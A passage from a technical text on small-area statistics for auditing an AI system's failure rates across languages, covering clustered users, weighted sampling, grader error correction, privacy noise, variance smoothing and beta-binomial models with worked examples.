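Suppose the 40 conversations in the invented audit came from 10 users with four conversations each. If the system fails a user once because of her dialect, it will probably fail her again, so her second conversation adds less information than a conversation with someone new. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations from the same user. It is 0 if outcomes from the same user are no more alike than outcomes from different users, and 1 if each user's conversations all have the same outcome.

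The variance of an average of n cases is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². Each case has a variance of θ(1 − θ), plus a covariance of ρθ(1 − θ) with each of the m − 1 other cases from the same user. Adding these up over all n cases gives

D = [θ(1 − θ) / n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second factor is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that sampled people within neighborhoods. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to texts written by the same person.

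With ρ = 0.5 and four conversations per user, the design effect is 2.5. The 40 conversations give as much information as 16 independent ones, and the sampling variance D rises from 0.00184 to 0.0046. The weight on the direct estimate drops from 0.18 to 0.08, and the Fay-Herriot estimate for 6 failures in 40 falls from 9.3% to 8.6%. With clustering this strong, if one of a user's conversations fails, another has a 54% chance of failing, compared with 8% for a conversation picked at random.

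Checking more conversations from the same ten users would barely help. A hundred conversations, ten per user, would give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and checking even more from these users could never give more than 20 would. Forty conversations from 40 different users would count as 40 independent ones.

If every language has this much clustering and the auditor ignores it, her D will be too small and she will overestimate A. With enough languages to measure the scatter precisely, she would estimate A as 0.0032 instead of 0.0004 and put a weight of 0.63 on the direct estimate. Her estimate for the language with 6 failures would be 12.4%, and the typical error would be 4.3 percentage points instead of 1.9.

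When users have different numbers of cases, Anglin suggests using the average for m. This can badly understate the design effect if one user supplies most of the cases. Suppose one user supplied 22 of the 40 conversations and nine others supplied two each. The average per user is still four, but the exact formula averages m over conversations instead of users, which gives 13. The design effect is then 7, so the 40 conversations provide as much information as fewer than six independent ones.

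### Clustering in real evaluations

Herlihy and colleagues found that clustering could change the conclusions of a speech recognition study. They reanalyzed data that Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020 on systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. The data contain 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers, or about 41 per speaker. Herlihy and colleagues first treated the snippets as independent, as the original study had. They then averaged each speaker's word error rates and treated the speakers as independent.

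In the snippet-level analysis, race and gender interacted (p < 0.001), meaning the gap between Black and white speakers differed between men and women. In the speaker-level analysis, race and gender each still predicted the error rate, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. Herlihy and colleagues conclude only that these data can't establish an interaction. With 105 speakers in four groups, a real one could easily go undetected.

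Other researchers have measured how much clustering matters in evaluations of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which include the covariances between related cases. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, applied them to chatbot logs, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applied them to people's votes on chatbot answers in Arena, a site for comparing models. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, resampled whole recordings of counselling sessions instead of single utterances. The table shows how many times larger the standard errors became or, for Schessl, how many times wider the intervals became.

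| Data | What related cases share | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot log, largest increase (Kireyev) | User | 6.55 times |
| DROP, a reading test (Miller) | Text passage | 3.05 times |
| MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test (Miller) | Question, in translation | 1.88 times |
| Counselling sessions, median (Schessl) | Recording | 1.73 times |
| RACE-H, a reading test (Miller) | Text passage | 1.10 times |
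| Arena votes, median (*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*) | Prompt | 1.00 times |

Squaring these factors gives design effects from 43 down to 1. Clustering by prompt made no difference in Arena because people rarely reuse a prompt. In Kireyev's log, the average user had about three conversations, so a design effect of 43 is possible only if some users had dozens. Kireyev was estimating how a refusal affects whether users continue a conversation, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to a failure rate. Accounting for repeated users widened the 95% interval for that effect from between 6.0 and 10.3 percentage points to between −5.9 and 22.2, which includes zero.

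Messages within a conversation are also related. Schessl tested 113 associations between conversation metrics and labels for manipulative behavior, and 65 passed the usual screening for significance. Once the analysis allowed for dependence, 46% of those 65 were no longer significant. This may be an extreme case, since the data came from four users, one of whom supplied 79% of it. In three public collections of dialogues, the share of significant associations that lost significance was between 0% and about 5%.

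The auditor has to estimate ρ, which varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a ρ of about 0.74 for mathematics problems generated from the same template, but only about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software repository. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when 100 mathematics problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

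A small subgroup has too few users to estimate its own ρ well. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole templates raised coverage to only 85% when there were ten templates, and the same method's coverage was 53% for coding tasks from two repositories. Widening the intervals with a ρ estimated from other data gave coverage of 93% to 98%. An auditor with ten Latvian users should therefore estimate ρ from all languages or an earlier audit. For the direct estimate's interval, Anglin also reduces the effective sample size to allow for the small number of people, from 16 to 12 in the invented audit. On small evaluations, a Bayesian model of the clusters worked better for Bowyer and colleagues than normal-approximation intervals.

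The value of ρ also depends on the definition of failure. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports an experiment on documents in which the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations when the threshold was at the median, and about 621 when it was at the 95th percentile. A ρ estimated from quality scores or from a common failure may therefore be wrong for a rare failure.

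A cluster can also span several subgroups. MGSM uses the same questions in every language, so an unusually hard set raises the measured failure rate in all of them. The sampling errors are then correlated, as they are when subgroups overlap. This makes the direct estimates scatter less than D implies, so the auditor underestimates A. Miller's figures for MGSM imply a correlation of about 0.28 between languages. If the invented audit used 40 translated questions with that correlation, the estimate of A would usually be zero.

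### Extra cases from a filter

A random sample contains few failures, so an auditor may check extra cases where failures are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. Content with a high risk score is more likely to enter the daily sample, which multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 in three policy areas.

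The raw failure rate in such a sample is too high. To correct it, the auditor weights each case by 1 divided by its probability of selection. A case with a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for 50 cases. The direct estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the total weight of all checked cases.

Suppose a language has 10,000 conversations and a filter flags 1,000 of them. The failure rate is 44% for flagged conversations and 4% for the rest, or 8% overall. If the auditor draws at random within each part, the sampling variance is

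D = 0.1² × (0.44 × 0.56) / (flagged cases checked) + 0.9² × (0.04 × 0.96) / (other cases checked).

The table shows four ways to divide 40 checks. The last column gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

| Flagged cases checked | Other cases checked | Failures found, on average | D | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 3.2 | 0.00148 | 50 |
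| 9 | 31 | 5.2 | 0.00128 | 58 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.6 | 0.00168 | 44 |
| 35 | 5 | 15.6 | 0.00629 | 12 |

Sampling a moderate number of extra flagged cases improves precision, but the sample with the most failures gives by far the least precise estimate. In that sample, each of the five unflagged conversations represents 1,800 conversations, so a single failure among them adds 18 points to the estimate. About four times in five, none of the five is a failure, and the estimate is around 4%, half the true rate.

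A common shortcut for weighted data is Kish's effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It gives 24 for the even split instead of the correct 44, because it assumes the weights are unrelated to failure. It is useful as a warning about uneven weights, which is how Dobi and colleagues use it, but it is unsuitable for calculating D here.

Dobi and colleagues tested the tradeoff in a simulation with 10,000 checked items and a violation rate of 0.5%. Sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the intervals by about 46%, but using the score's fourth power made them 2.9 times wider than using the score itself. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with a method that makes a model fail more often, then reweights its failures to estimate the original rate. The estimate's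 variance is large if a few failures carry most of the weight, and the sample can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

Unequal sampling is especially risky for small subgroups. Pinterest uses one sample to estimate rates for every country and many other segments, but a sampling plan that works for the whole population may yield only a few heavily weighted cases in a language with few users. If the filter also works badly in that language, most of the failures there will be among those cases.

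### Complaints and other samples of unknown origin

The auditor can use the cases from the filter because she knows each one's probability of selection. She doesn't know how likely a user was to complain, so she can't calculate weights for complaints. She also can't calculate a design-based sampling variance for them, because she has no sampling procedure to repeat.

The sampling variance θ(1 − θ)/n can be computed even when the sample consists of user complaints. Suppose the auditor reviews 400 complaints in one language and confirms 300 failures. The result, 75%, is the share of complaints that were justified, not the system's failure rate. If she enters it as a direct estimate in the invented audit, the model gives it a weight of 0.68 and estimates that the system fails 54% of the time. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports,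 partly because some users don't report content they went looking for.

Complaints can serve as a covariate, and they can also be included in a probability sample. The auditor could check every conversation that led to a complaint and a random sample of the rest. The selection probability is then 1 for the complaint cases and known for the others.

Weighting can't make a sample represent cases that had no chance of selection. In one of Qiu's designs, all 40 coding tasks came from a single repository, and nine of the 12 repositories could not be chosen because they were too small.

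### Mistakes by the graders

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a grader catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The recorded failure rate is, on average,

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

If the true failure rate is 3% and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the grader correctly records failures in 2.7% of all cases and wrongly records them in another 2.9%, so the recorded rate is 5.6%. More than half of the recorded failures are false. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. With 4,000 cases, a typical 95% interval would run from about 4.9% to 6.3%, and such intervals would almost always miss the true 3%.

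False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the recorded violations false. Missed failures can also make a rate meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader in a commercial system that caught only about a fifth of failure patterns. If such a grader records no failures, its 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate. Arawjo found that tests on raw automated grades produced false findings even when agreement with human graders was high.

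If the auditor knows the grader's accuracy, she can solve the equation for θ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the result, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, for language models used as graders:

θ = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (5.6% − 3%) / 0.87, or 3%. Dividing by 0.87 also raises the standard error by 15%. With a weak grader, the denominator is close to zero and the correction becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. The result can also be negative. One recorded failure in 40 cases gives −0.6%, which an auditor would usually raise to zero.

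In practice, she has to estimate the grader's accuracy from cases with human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a real grader with accuracy close to that in the example, with a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. With three errors in 94 cases, the false positive rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. A recorded rate of 5.6% is then compatible with true rates from zero to about 5%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which counted mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, avoided this problem by applying the correction only within a preselected set of reports where such mentions were common. An auditor could similarly correct the grades within the flagged cases, though she would still have to handle mistakes in the rest.

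Correcting every language's failure rate with the same accuracy figures correlates the errors in the corrected rates. If the auditor uses a specificity of 96% when the true figure is 97%, every language's corrected rate will be about 1.1 points too low. Adding more languages doesn't average out this shared error. When the specificity is estimated from 94 cases, the error is typically about two points, as large as the typical real difference between languages in the invented audit.

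The shared error shifts all the direct estimates together, so the regression absorbs it and the scatter barely changes. If the auditor adds it to each language's D as if it were independent, she will expect more scatter than there is and underestimate A. She should include the covariances in the model or report the shared error separately.

A grader whose accuracy differs between languages causes a bigger problem. The table applies the same correction to every language, based on a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, even if those figures are wrong for some languages.

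| True failure rate | Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | Recorded rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 97% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 90% | 92% | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 90% | 97% | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 97% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

In the last row, the grader misses half of the failures in a badly served language, and the estimated rate is still about half the true rate after the correction. The recorded grades contain no sign of the problem, and the model treats the errors as real differences between languages. If the grader is less accurate in languages with little training text, and the auditor uses the amount of training text as a covariate, the regression's predictions will include the grader's bias.

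Measuring the grader's accuracy separately in each language requires many human labels. Estimating a specificity of 97% with a standard error of one point takes about 290 cases that humans have judged acceptable. If humans instead labeled a random sample of about that size, the auditor could estimate a 3% failure rate just as precisely without the grader. Combining automated grades with a small set of human labels can work better than this comparison suggests, but the labels must still represent each language.

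Repeating the automated grading doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that repeated judgments of the same item are correlated and calculates a design effect for them. A human grader can also make the same error across cases. If one person grades all the Maltese conversations and is stricter than the other graders, the Maltese failure rate will be too high however many she grades.

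### Updates during the audit

If the developer updates the system during the audit, direct estimates can differ between languages just because the checked conversations come from different dates. Suppose an update in the middle of October cuts the failure rate from 12% to 4% in every language, and half of each language's conversations took place before it. Every language then has an October failure rate of 8%. If 30 of the 40 checked Estonian conversations date from before the update, the direct estimate for Estonian will average 10%. If only 10 of the 40 checked Latvian conversations do, the estimate for Latvian will average 6%.

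The auditor can prevent this by checking the same share of conversations from each period in every language, or correct it by weighting the periods by their traffic. If she wants the failure rate of the current version, she counts only conversations after the update towards y, which makes n smaller.

Users' requests can change even when the model doesn't. In Kireyev's largest log, which contains risky conversations with a single version of GPT-4 Turbo, the refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024, apparently because users' requests had changed. An audit of November's conversations would have underestimated March's refusal rate.

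Updating an automated grader can also change the recorded rate, even if the audited system stays the same. Dobi and colleagues use a fixed version of the grading model where they can and check each new version against expert labels. They found sensitivity differences of at least ten percentage points between models.

### Noise added for privacy

A company may add random noise to its failure rates before publishing them, so that nobody can work out what happened in one person's conversation. Unlike the other errors, this noise has a variance that the company sets by formula. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* describes a standard method, which adds normally distributed noise with variance

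Δ² / (2b).

Here Δ is the most the published rate could change if one record changed, and b is the privacy budget. A smaller b gives stronger privacy and more noise.

With 40 equally weighted conversations, changing one outcome changes the rate by 1/40, so Δ is 0.025. If b is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The auditor adds the noise variance, 0.000625, to the sampling variance of 0.00184. The weight on the direct estimate falls from 0.18 to 0.14, and the Fay-Herriot estimate for a published rate of 15% falls from 9.3% to 9.0%.

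Repeated users and unequal weights both increase the noise. If the company protects all of a user's four conversations together, instead of a single conversation, Δ is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of ten points. In a weighted sample, Δ is the largest weight's share of the total. For the sample of 35 flagged and five other conversations, that share is 18%, so the noise would have a standard deviation of 18 points and make the published rate almost useless.

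The auditor can treat the noise variance as known exactly if the company discloses Δ and b and publishes the noisy rates unchanged. If the company raises negative rates to zero, the published rates for languages with few failures will be too high on average.

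## Ways to estimate the sampling variances or avoid needing them

Except for any part due to privacy noise, the sampling variance D has to be estimated from the audit, and a language's own few failures give a poor estimate. An auditor can also use data from other subgroups to estimate D, or avoid needing D by modeling the failure counts directly.

A subgroup with 0 failures in 40 cases makes the remedies easy to compare. As in the invented audit, the regression estimate is 8% and A is 0.0004. The raw variance, D̂ = y(1 − y)/n, is zero here, so using it in place of the true D gives a Fay-Herriot estimate of 0%.

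### One variance for every subgroup

Pooling assumes that single cases vary equally in every subgroup, so that

D = σ²/n.

Herlihy and colleagues estimate each subgroup's variance with the bootstrap and multiply it by n to get the variance of a single case. They then average the results, giving larger subgroups more weight:

σ² = Σ n(nD̂) / Σ n.

Using y(1 − y)/n as the raw variance gives a σ² of 0.070 for the earlier six-language audit. If the auditor had found no failures in language 2, the raw variance for that language would have been zero, but σ² would have been 0.069 and D for that language would have dropped only from 0.00176 to 0.00171.

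Herlihy and colleagues tested pooling on 20 random samples of 5,000 diabetes patients, using six measures such as accuracy and the false negative rate. With pooled variances, normal-approximation intervals around the direct estimates contained the true values about as often as they should, so the normal approximation did little harm in these data. The intervals contained the true values much less often when the variances were estimated separately. Intervals taken directly from bootstrap percentiles also contained them far less often than they should.

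The coverage figures are averages over all 32 subgroups, and for yes-or-no outcomes a single σ² can't be right for all of them. The variance of one case is θ(1 − θ), which is 0.0196 at a 2% failure rate, 0.0736 at 8% and 0.16 at 20%. If the auditor uses 0.0736 for every language with 40 cases, each direct interval is the estimate ± 8.4 percentage points. It contains the true rate nearly 100% of the time when that rate is 2%, but only 84% of the time when it is 20%. Average coverage can therefore be acceptable even when the intervals for languages with high failure rates are too narrow.

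A wrong σ² also does more harm in a Fay-Herriot model than in Herlihy and colleagues' method, which uses the variances only to weight subgroups in a regression. The Fay-Herriot model also uses them to estimate A and the error of each combined estimate.

The auditor can let the variance follow the predicted failure rate instead:

D = r(1 − r)/n,

where r is the subgroup's regression estimate. She starts with the pooled variance, fits β and A, recalculates D from the predicted rates, and repeats until the results settle. The invented audit has used this formula all along, and for 0 failures in 40 it gives 6.6%.

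With this method, a language with a bad regression estimate also gets a bad variance. If the true rate is 20% and r is 8%, D comes out as 0.00184 instead of 0.004. The weight on the direct estimate is then 0.18 instead of 0.09, which makes the problem easier to notice, but the reported error is too small. A linear regression can also predict a rate below zero, which makes the variance negative.

### Smoothing the variances against sample size

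To smooth the variances, government statisticians fit

log D̂ = η₀ + η₁ log n + error

to all subgroups and use the exponential of each fitted value as D. For simple random samples with similar failure rates, η₁ should be close to −1. The method can also pick up other patterns, such as larger design effects in larger samples. It assumes that two subgroups with the same sample size have the same D, unless the regression includes other covariates.

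*Development of a small area estimation system at Statistics Canada* shows a more careful version. The agency estimated unemployment rates for 149 Canadian cities in May 2016. Its smoothing regression used the logarithm of each city's adult population, along with log z and log(1 − z), where z was the share of adults receiving employment insurance. This mirrors the formula for a yes-or-no outcome,

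log D = log θ + log(1 − θ) − log n,

with z in place of the unknown rate and population in place of sample size. An auditor could do the same with the failure rate of the system's previous version as z.

Zero variances are a problem because zero has no logarithm. In nine of the cities, the estimated unemployment rate and its variance were both zero. Statistics Canada left these cities out of its models, along with nine others where the survey had reached fewer than ten people in the labour force, and used the regression estimate alone for all 18. An auditor who did the same would estimate an 8% failure rate for the language with no failures in 40 cases, ignoring those 40 cases. She could instead leave the language out only when fitting the smoothing line, then use the line to get a variance for a sample of 40.

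That keeps the language in the audit, but the line can be biased in two ways. The exponential of an average logarithm is lower than the ordinary average, which makes the smoothed variances too small. Samples with no failures have the smallest raw variances, so leaving them out makes the smoothed variances too large. For samples of 40, the smoothed variances end up about 10% too low when the failure rate is 8% and about 25% too high when it is 3%. The auditor can largely correct both errors by multiplying all the smoothed variances by one constant, chosen so that their total matches the total of the raw variances, including the zeros. Without the correction, her estimate for 0 failures in 40 would be 6.4%.

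Statistics Canada kept the raw variances for 35 cities with more than 400 sampled people in the labour force, so that a poorly fitting smoothing model couldn't pull a reliable estimate away from the city's own data. With 400 cases, the raw variance is typically off by about 15% when the failure rate is 8% and about 28% when it is 3%, so an auditor of rarer failures would need a higher cutoff.

The agency also considers a slight overestimate of D harmless and warns mainly against underestimates, which make the results look too precise. That advice doesn't apply to small audits, where overestimating D by only 20% can reduce the estimate of A to nearly zero.

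### Adding invented cases

Another way to deal with a zero variance is to add data. Dong and colleagues did this for the 12 of 300 Kenyan areas whose antenatal care data gave no usable variance. A typical area had only 29 women in the sample, from five clusters of neighboring households. To each of the 12 areas they added a "phantom" cluster with the same rate as the larger region around it and the average weight of that region's clusters. The usual formula then gives a positive variance.

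The method assumes that the area resembles the surrounding region. It also pulls the area's direct estimate towards the regional rate before the Fay-Herriot model shrinks it again. Only areas whose variance estimate failed get the extra data, so the other areas keep their noisy variance estimates.

The result also depends on whether the auditor models failure rates or their log odds. Suppose she adds four phantom conversations with a failure rate of 8% to the language with no failures. The language then has 0.32 failures in 44 cases, a rate of 0.7%. If she models failure rates directly, D̂ is only 0.00016, γ is 0.71, and the estimate is 2.8%. If she models the log odds, as Dong and colleagues did, the variance is very large for a rate this close to zero, so the direct estimate gets almost no weight and the result is 7.6%. Pooling gives 6.6%, so the phantom data leave too much weight on the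 observed zero when she models rates and too little when she models log odds.

### Modeling rates and variances together

Smoothing produces a single figure for each D and then treats it as known. Joint models treat D as a second unknown, alongside the failure rate. You and Chapman proposed an influential version in 2006, which adds an equation for the raw variances to the Fay-Herriot model:

y ~ N(θ, D)

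θ ~ N(x′β, A)

(n − 1)D̂/D ~ chi-squared with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The last line describes how much a sample variance fluctuates when the individual measurements are normally distributed. The model of You and Chapman gives each D its own nearly flat prior, so it allows for uncertainty about D but doesn't share information about it between subgroups.

*Bayesian Estimators for Small Area Models Shrinking Both Means and Variances* replaces the flat priors with a prior whose scale is the same for all subgroups. With the recommended settings, the estimate of D is a weighted average of a value shared by all subgroups and an estimate from the subgroup's own data. The shared value gets a weight of 1/(n/2 + 1), which is 22% with seven observations and about 5% with 40.

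These models usually require simulation, but Tamae and Kubokawa (2018), in *Small Area Predictors with Dual Shrinkage of Means and Variances*, derive an approximate formula. They replace D with

(νD̂ + b) / (ν + a + 1),

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, and the constants a and b come from the variances of all the subgroups. The auditor then calculates γ as usual. The approximation is accurate for large ν. Tamae and Kubokawa use it for small samples too, and prove that it always shrinks the direct estimate less than the exact calculation would.

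Watakajaturaphon and Fúquene-Patiño use a model that pulls each variance towards the smoothing line described above. The amount of pull can differ between subgroups, so a subgroup whose variance clearly doesn't fit the line can keep its own value. They compared this model with three earlier ones in simulations with 30 groups, most of which had 7 to 20 observations. The table gives their results and those of an earlier simulation from *Bayesian Estimators*, which had 30 groups of seven observations each. The two sets of errors aren't comparable because the settings differ.

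| Observations per group | Model | Squared error, variances | Squared error, means | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 100 | You and Chapman | 0.777 | 1.358 | 94.0% |
| 7 to 100 | Shared scale | 0.671 | 1.376 | 93.0% |
| 7 to 100 | Shared scale and log n | 0.672 | 1.344 | 94.7% |
| 7 to 100 | Watakajaturaphon and Fúquene-Patiño | 0.134 | 1.339 | 94.9% |
| 7 | You and Chapman | 3.894 | 1.275 | 93.2% |
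| 7 | Shared scale | 2.325 | 1.120 | 95.6% |
| 7 | Shared scale and a covariate | 2.087 | 1.102 | 95.3% |

In the first simulation, the newest model's squared error was 83% lower than You and Chapman's for the variances but only 1.4% lower for the means. The error of the means could not fall much further, because the γD formula gives an average squared error of about 1.25 even when β, A and every D are known exactly. A better D improves the estimates only through the weight, and moderate errors in the weight add little to the squared error. With seven observations per group, sharing information about the variances helped more, reducing the squared error of the means by 12% to 14%.

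The simulation also suited the new model. In one of its four scenarios, the true variances lay exactly on the smoothing line, and in the other three some of them differed from it by only about 1%. Plain smoothing might have done nearly as well, but it wasn't in the comparison. The shared-scale model assumes that variances fall in proportion to 1/n, which wasn't true in this simulation. Its estimates of the means were slightly worse than You and Chapman's, but its variance estimates were better.

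All of these simulations used normally distributed outcomes. Watakajaturaphon and Fúquene-Patiño also applied their model to the share of people with at least a high school education in Colombian municipalities, but an application can't show how far the estimates are from the true rates, which are unknown. There are good reasons to expect worse results for rare failures.

With yes-or-no data, D̂ adds no information beyond y and n because it is a function of them. A joint model that treats y and D̂ as separate evidence therefore counts the same failures twice.

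The chi-squared equation also makes the raw variance look far more reliable than it is. For yes-or-no outcomes, the number of degrees of freedom that matches the actual fluctuation of D̂ is approximately

2nθ(1 − θ) / (1 − 2θ)².

With 40 cases, the estimated sampling variance has about 8 effective degrees of freedom at a failure rate of 8% and fewer than 3 at 3%, while the model assumes 39. The newest model can't easily correct for this, because it would treat the extra noise as real differences between languages in the true sampling variance D, and so shrink the variance estimates too little towards the fitted line.

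Finally, the chi-squared distribution assigns zero probability to an estimated variance of exactly zero, but samples with no failures produce that estimate and are common when failures are rare. If the auditor uses the shared-scale model anyway, with a shared value of 0.00184, D for 0 failures in 40 is only about a twentieth of that value. The combined estimate is then roughly 1.5%, much closer to the raw rate of zero than the evidence justifies.

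### The arcsine transform

A change of scale can remove the link between D and the failure rate. The auditor replaces each direct estimate with

z = arcsin(√y),

measured in radians. To see what this does to the variance, multiply the variance of y by the square of the slope of the transformation. The slope at θ is 1 / (2√(θ(1 − θ))), so

variance of z ≈ [θ(1 − θ)/n] × 1/[4θ(1 − θ)] = 1/(4n).

The auditor can transform each subgroup's observed failure rate p to z = arcsin(√p), whose sampling variance D is approximately 1/(4n) whatever the failure rate. For 40 cases, D is 0.00625. The auditor can then fit the Fay-Herriot model to the z values and convert the results back to rates with sin²(z).

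The approximation is accurate only if the curve is nearly straight over the likely range of y. It is poor for rare failures because the curve is steepest near zero. With 40 cases, the actual variance of z is 31% higher than 1/(4n) when the failure rate is 8%, and 65% higher when it is 3%.

Converting back also introduces a bias, because for rates below 50%, the average of many z values corresponds to a lower rate than the average of the rates. If the auditor averages z over many samples of 40 from a language with an 8% failure rate and converts the result back, she gets 7.3%. If the true rate is 3%, she gets 2.0%. Auditing more languages doesn't remove this bias, because every small sample has it.

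Part of the correction is simple. If the combined estimate on the new scale is z with error variance v, a better conversion is

½ − ½e^(−2v) cos(2z).

For 0 failures in 40, the plain conversion gives 5.4% and the corrected one 5.5%, so most of the gap from 6.6% remains. In 1948, Frank Anscombe proposed a more effective fix that adds 3/8 to the number of failures and 3/4 to the number of cases before transforming, and uses 1/(4n + 2) as the variance. With 40 cases and an 8% failure rate, this formula matches the actual variance to within 1%. At a 3% failure rate, the actual variance is about 21% lower than the formula's. With his fix, the estimate for 0 failures in 40 rises to 6.3%.

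### Models that use the counts directly

A binomial model doesn't need D at all. Let F be the number of failures in n checked cases. If the cases are independent,

F ~ Binomial(n, θ),

and the distribution itself determines how much F varies for any value of θ. The auditor still needs a second equation for how θ varies between subgroups. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1:

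θ ~ Beta(a, b).

Its mean is a/(a + b). Once the auditor has seen the data, the distribution for θ is Beta(a + F, b + n − F), with mean

(a + F) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore acts like a failures and b successes from earlier cases. To match the invented audit's mean of 8% and model variance of 0.0004, a + b has to be 183, so a is 14.64 and b is 168.36. For 0 failures in 40,

estimate = (14.64 + 0) / (183 + 40) = 6.6%.

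The 95% interval runs from 3.7% to 10.2%. The ordinary Fay-Herriot interval, with D calculated from the regression estimate, runs from 3.0% to 10.1%.

The two methods agree closely for other counts too. The weight on the direct estimate is n/(n + 183) in the beta-binomial model and n/(n + 184) in the Fay-Herriot model for the invented audit. An auditor who calculates D from the regression estimate therefore gets nearly the same rates from either model. The beta-binomial model mainly improves the estimates of uncertainty. It never produces a negative rate, and its typical error grows when the data indicate a higher rate. For 20 failures in 40, both models estimate 15.5%, but the typical error is 2.4 points in the beta-binomial model and 1.8 in the Fay-Herriot model.

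To include covariates, the auditor lets the mean of the Beta distribution vary by subgroup, with log odds x′β, and keeps a + b the same for all subgroups. She can estimate β and a + b by choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. This can fail because the best-fitting a + b can be infinite, which is the same as estimating A as zero.

A prior can prevent that, but it can also determine the result. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use a beta-binomial model for the accuracy of AI models on several tasks. They illustrate it with two simulated models, A and B, which differ only on a task with 200 questions, where A's true accuracy is 50% and B's is 52.5%. A bootstrap interval doesn't show which model has the better average, while the Bayesian interval correctly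 favors B. But the prior carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and is centered on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so it favored B before either model had answered a question.

For real benchmark data, Longjohn and colleagues use much vaguer priors, in which a and b each have a mean of 10,000. Even these could be a poor choice for an audit of ten languages, because the counts may not rule out a very large a + b. The prior would then favor such a large value, which would give every language nearly the same estimated rate.

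One experiment suggests that a count model can learn the spread of rates from very little data per group if there are many groups. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted Beta distributions to AI models' results on benchmark questions, with only five attempts at each question. They used the fits to predict results over 60 attempts, such as the chance that all 60 succeed, and compared the predictions with figures from 80 attempts. On sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, the average error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 12.9 when they used each question's raw success rate. On a set of 3,600 science questions, it was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7. The number of questions probably explains much of the larger gain, though the sets also differed in difficulty and in the AI models tested. The experiment tested the overall spread of rates, not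 the estimate for each question.

Tironi and colleagues also allow mixtures of up to four Beta distributions, which could help an auditor who is looking for badly served subgroups. Suppose 95% of languages follow the distribution above, while the other 5% have failure rates that average 30%, with a standard deviation of ten points. The estimates become:

| Failures in 40 cases | Single Beta distribution | Mixture |
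|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| 12 | 11.9% | 29% |

With 12 failures, the language almost certainly belongs to the badly served group, so the model stops pulling it towards 8%. But 5% of 24 languages is about one language, and counts from 24 languages can hardly show whether such a group exists. The auditor would have to assume it. (Even with 3,600 questions, the selection criterion that Tironi and colleagues used never chose more than one Beta distribution from five attempts per question.)

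The alternative to the Beta distribution is the logit-normal model, which keeps the binomial equation and the Fay-Herriot model's bell curve, but applies the curve to the log odds of failure:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = x′β + u, with u ~ N(0, A).

A now describes variation in log odds, so its value changes to about 0.074 to match the invented audit. If the median language has a failure rate of 8%, the estimate for a language with 0 failures in 40 is then about 6.8%. The estimate has no simple formula, but standard software can compute it quickly. This version is easier to extend to related languages, neighboring regions or covariates for individual cases.

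### Repeated users and unequal weights in count models

A binomial model doesn't need D, but it assumes that cases are independent and equally likely to be selected. If an auditor enters 40 conversations from ten users as 40 independent cases, the model will understate the uncertainty in its estimates, as a Fay-Herriot model does when D is too small.

The quickest fix is to divide both n and the number of failures by the design effect, which turns n into the effective sample size. With a design effect of 2.5, 6 failures in 40 become 2.4 in 16. The beta-binomial formula works with fractions, so the estimate is (14.64 + 2.4)/(183 + 16), or 8.6%, the same as the Fay-Herriot model gave with a corrected D. For 0 failures in 40, the estimate rises from 6.6% to 7.4%, because a sample with no failures is weaker evidence when it comes from only ten people.

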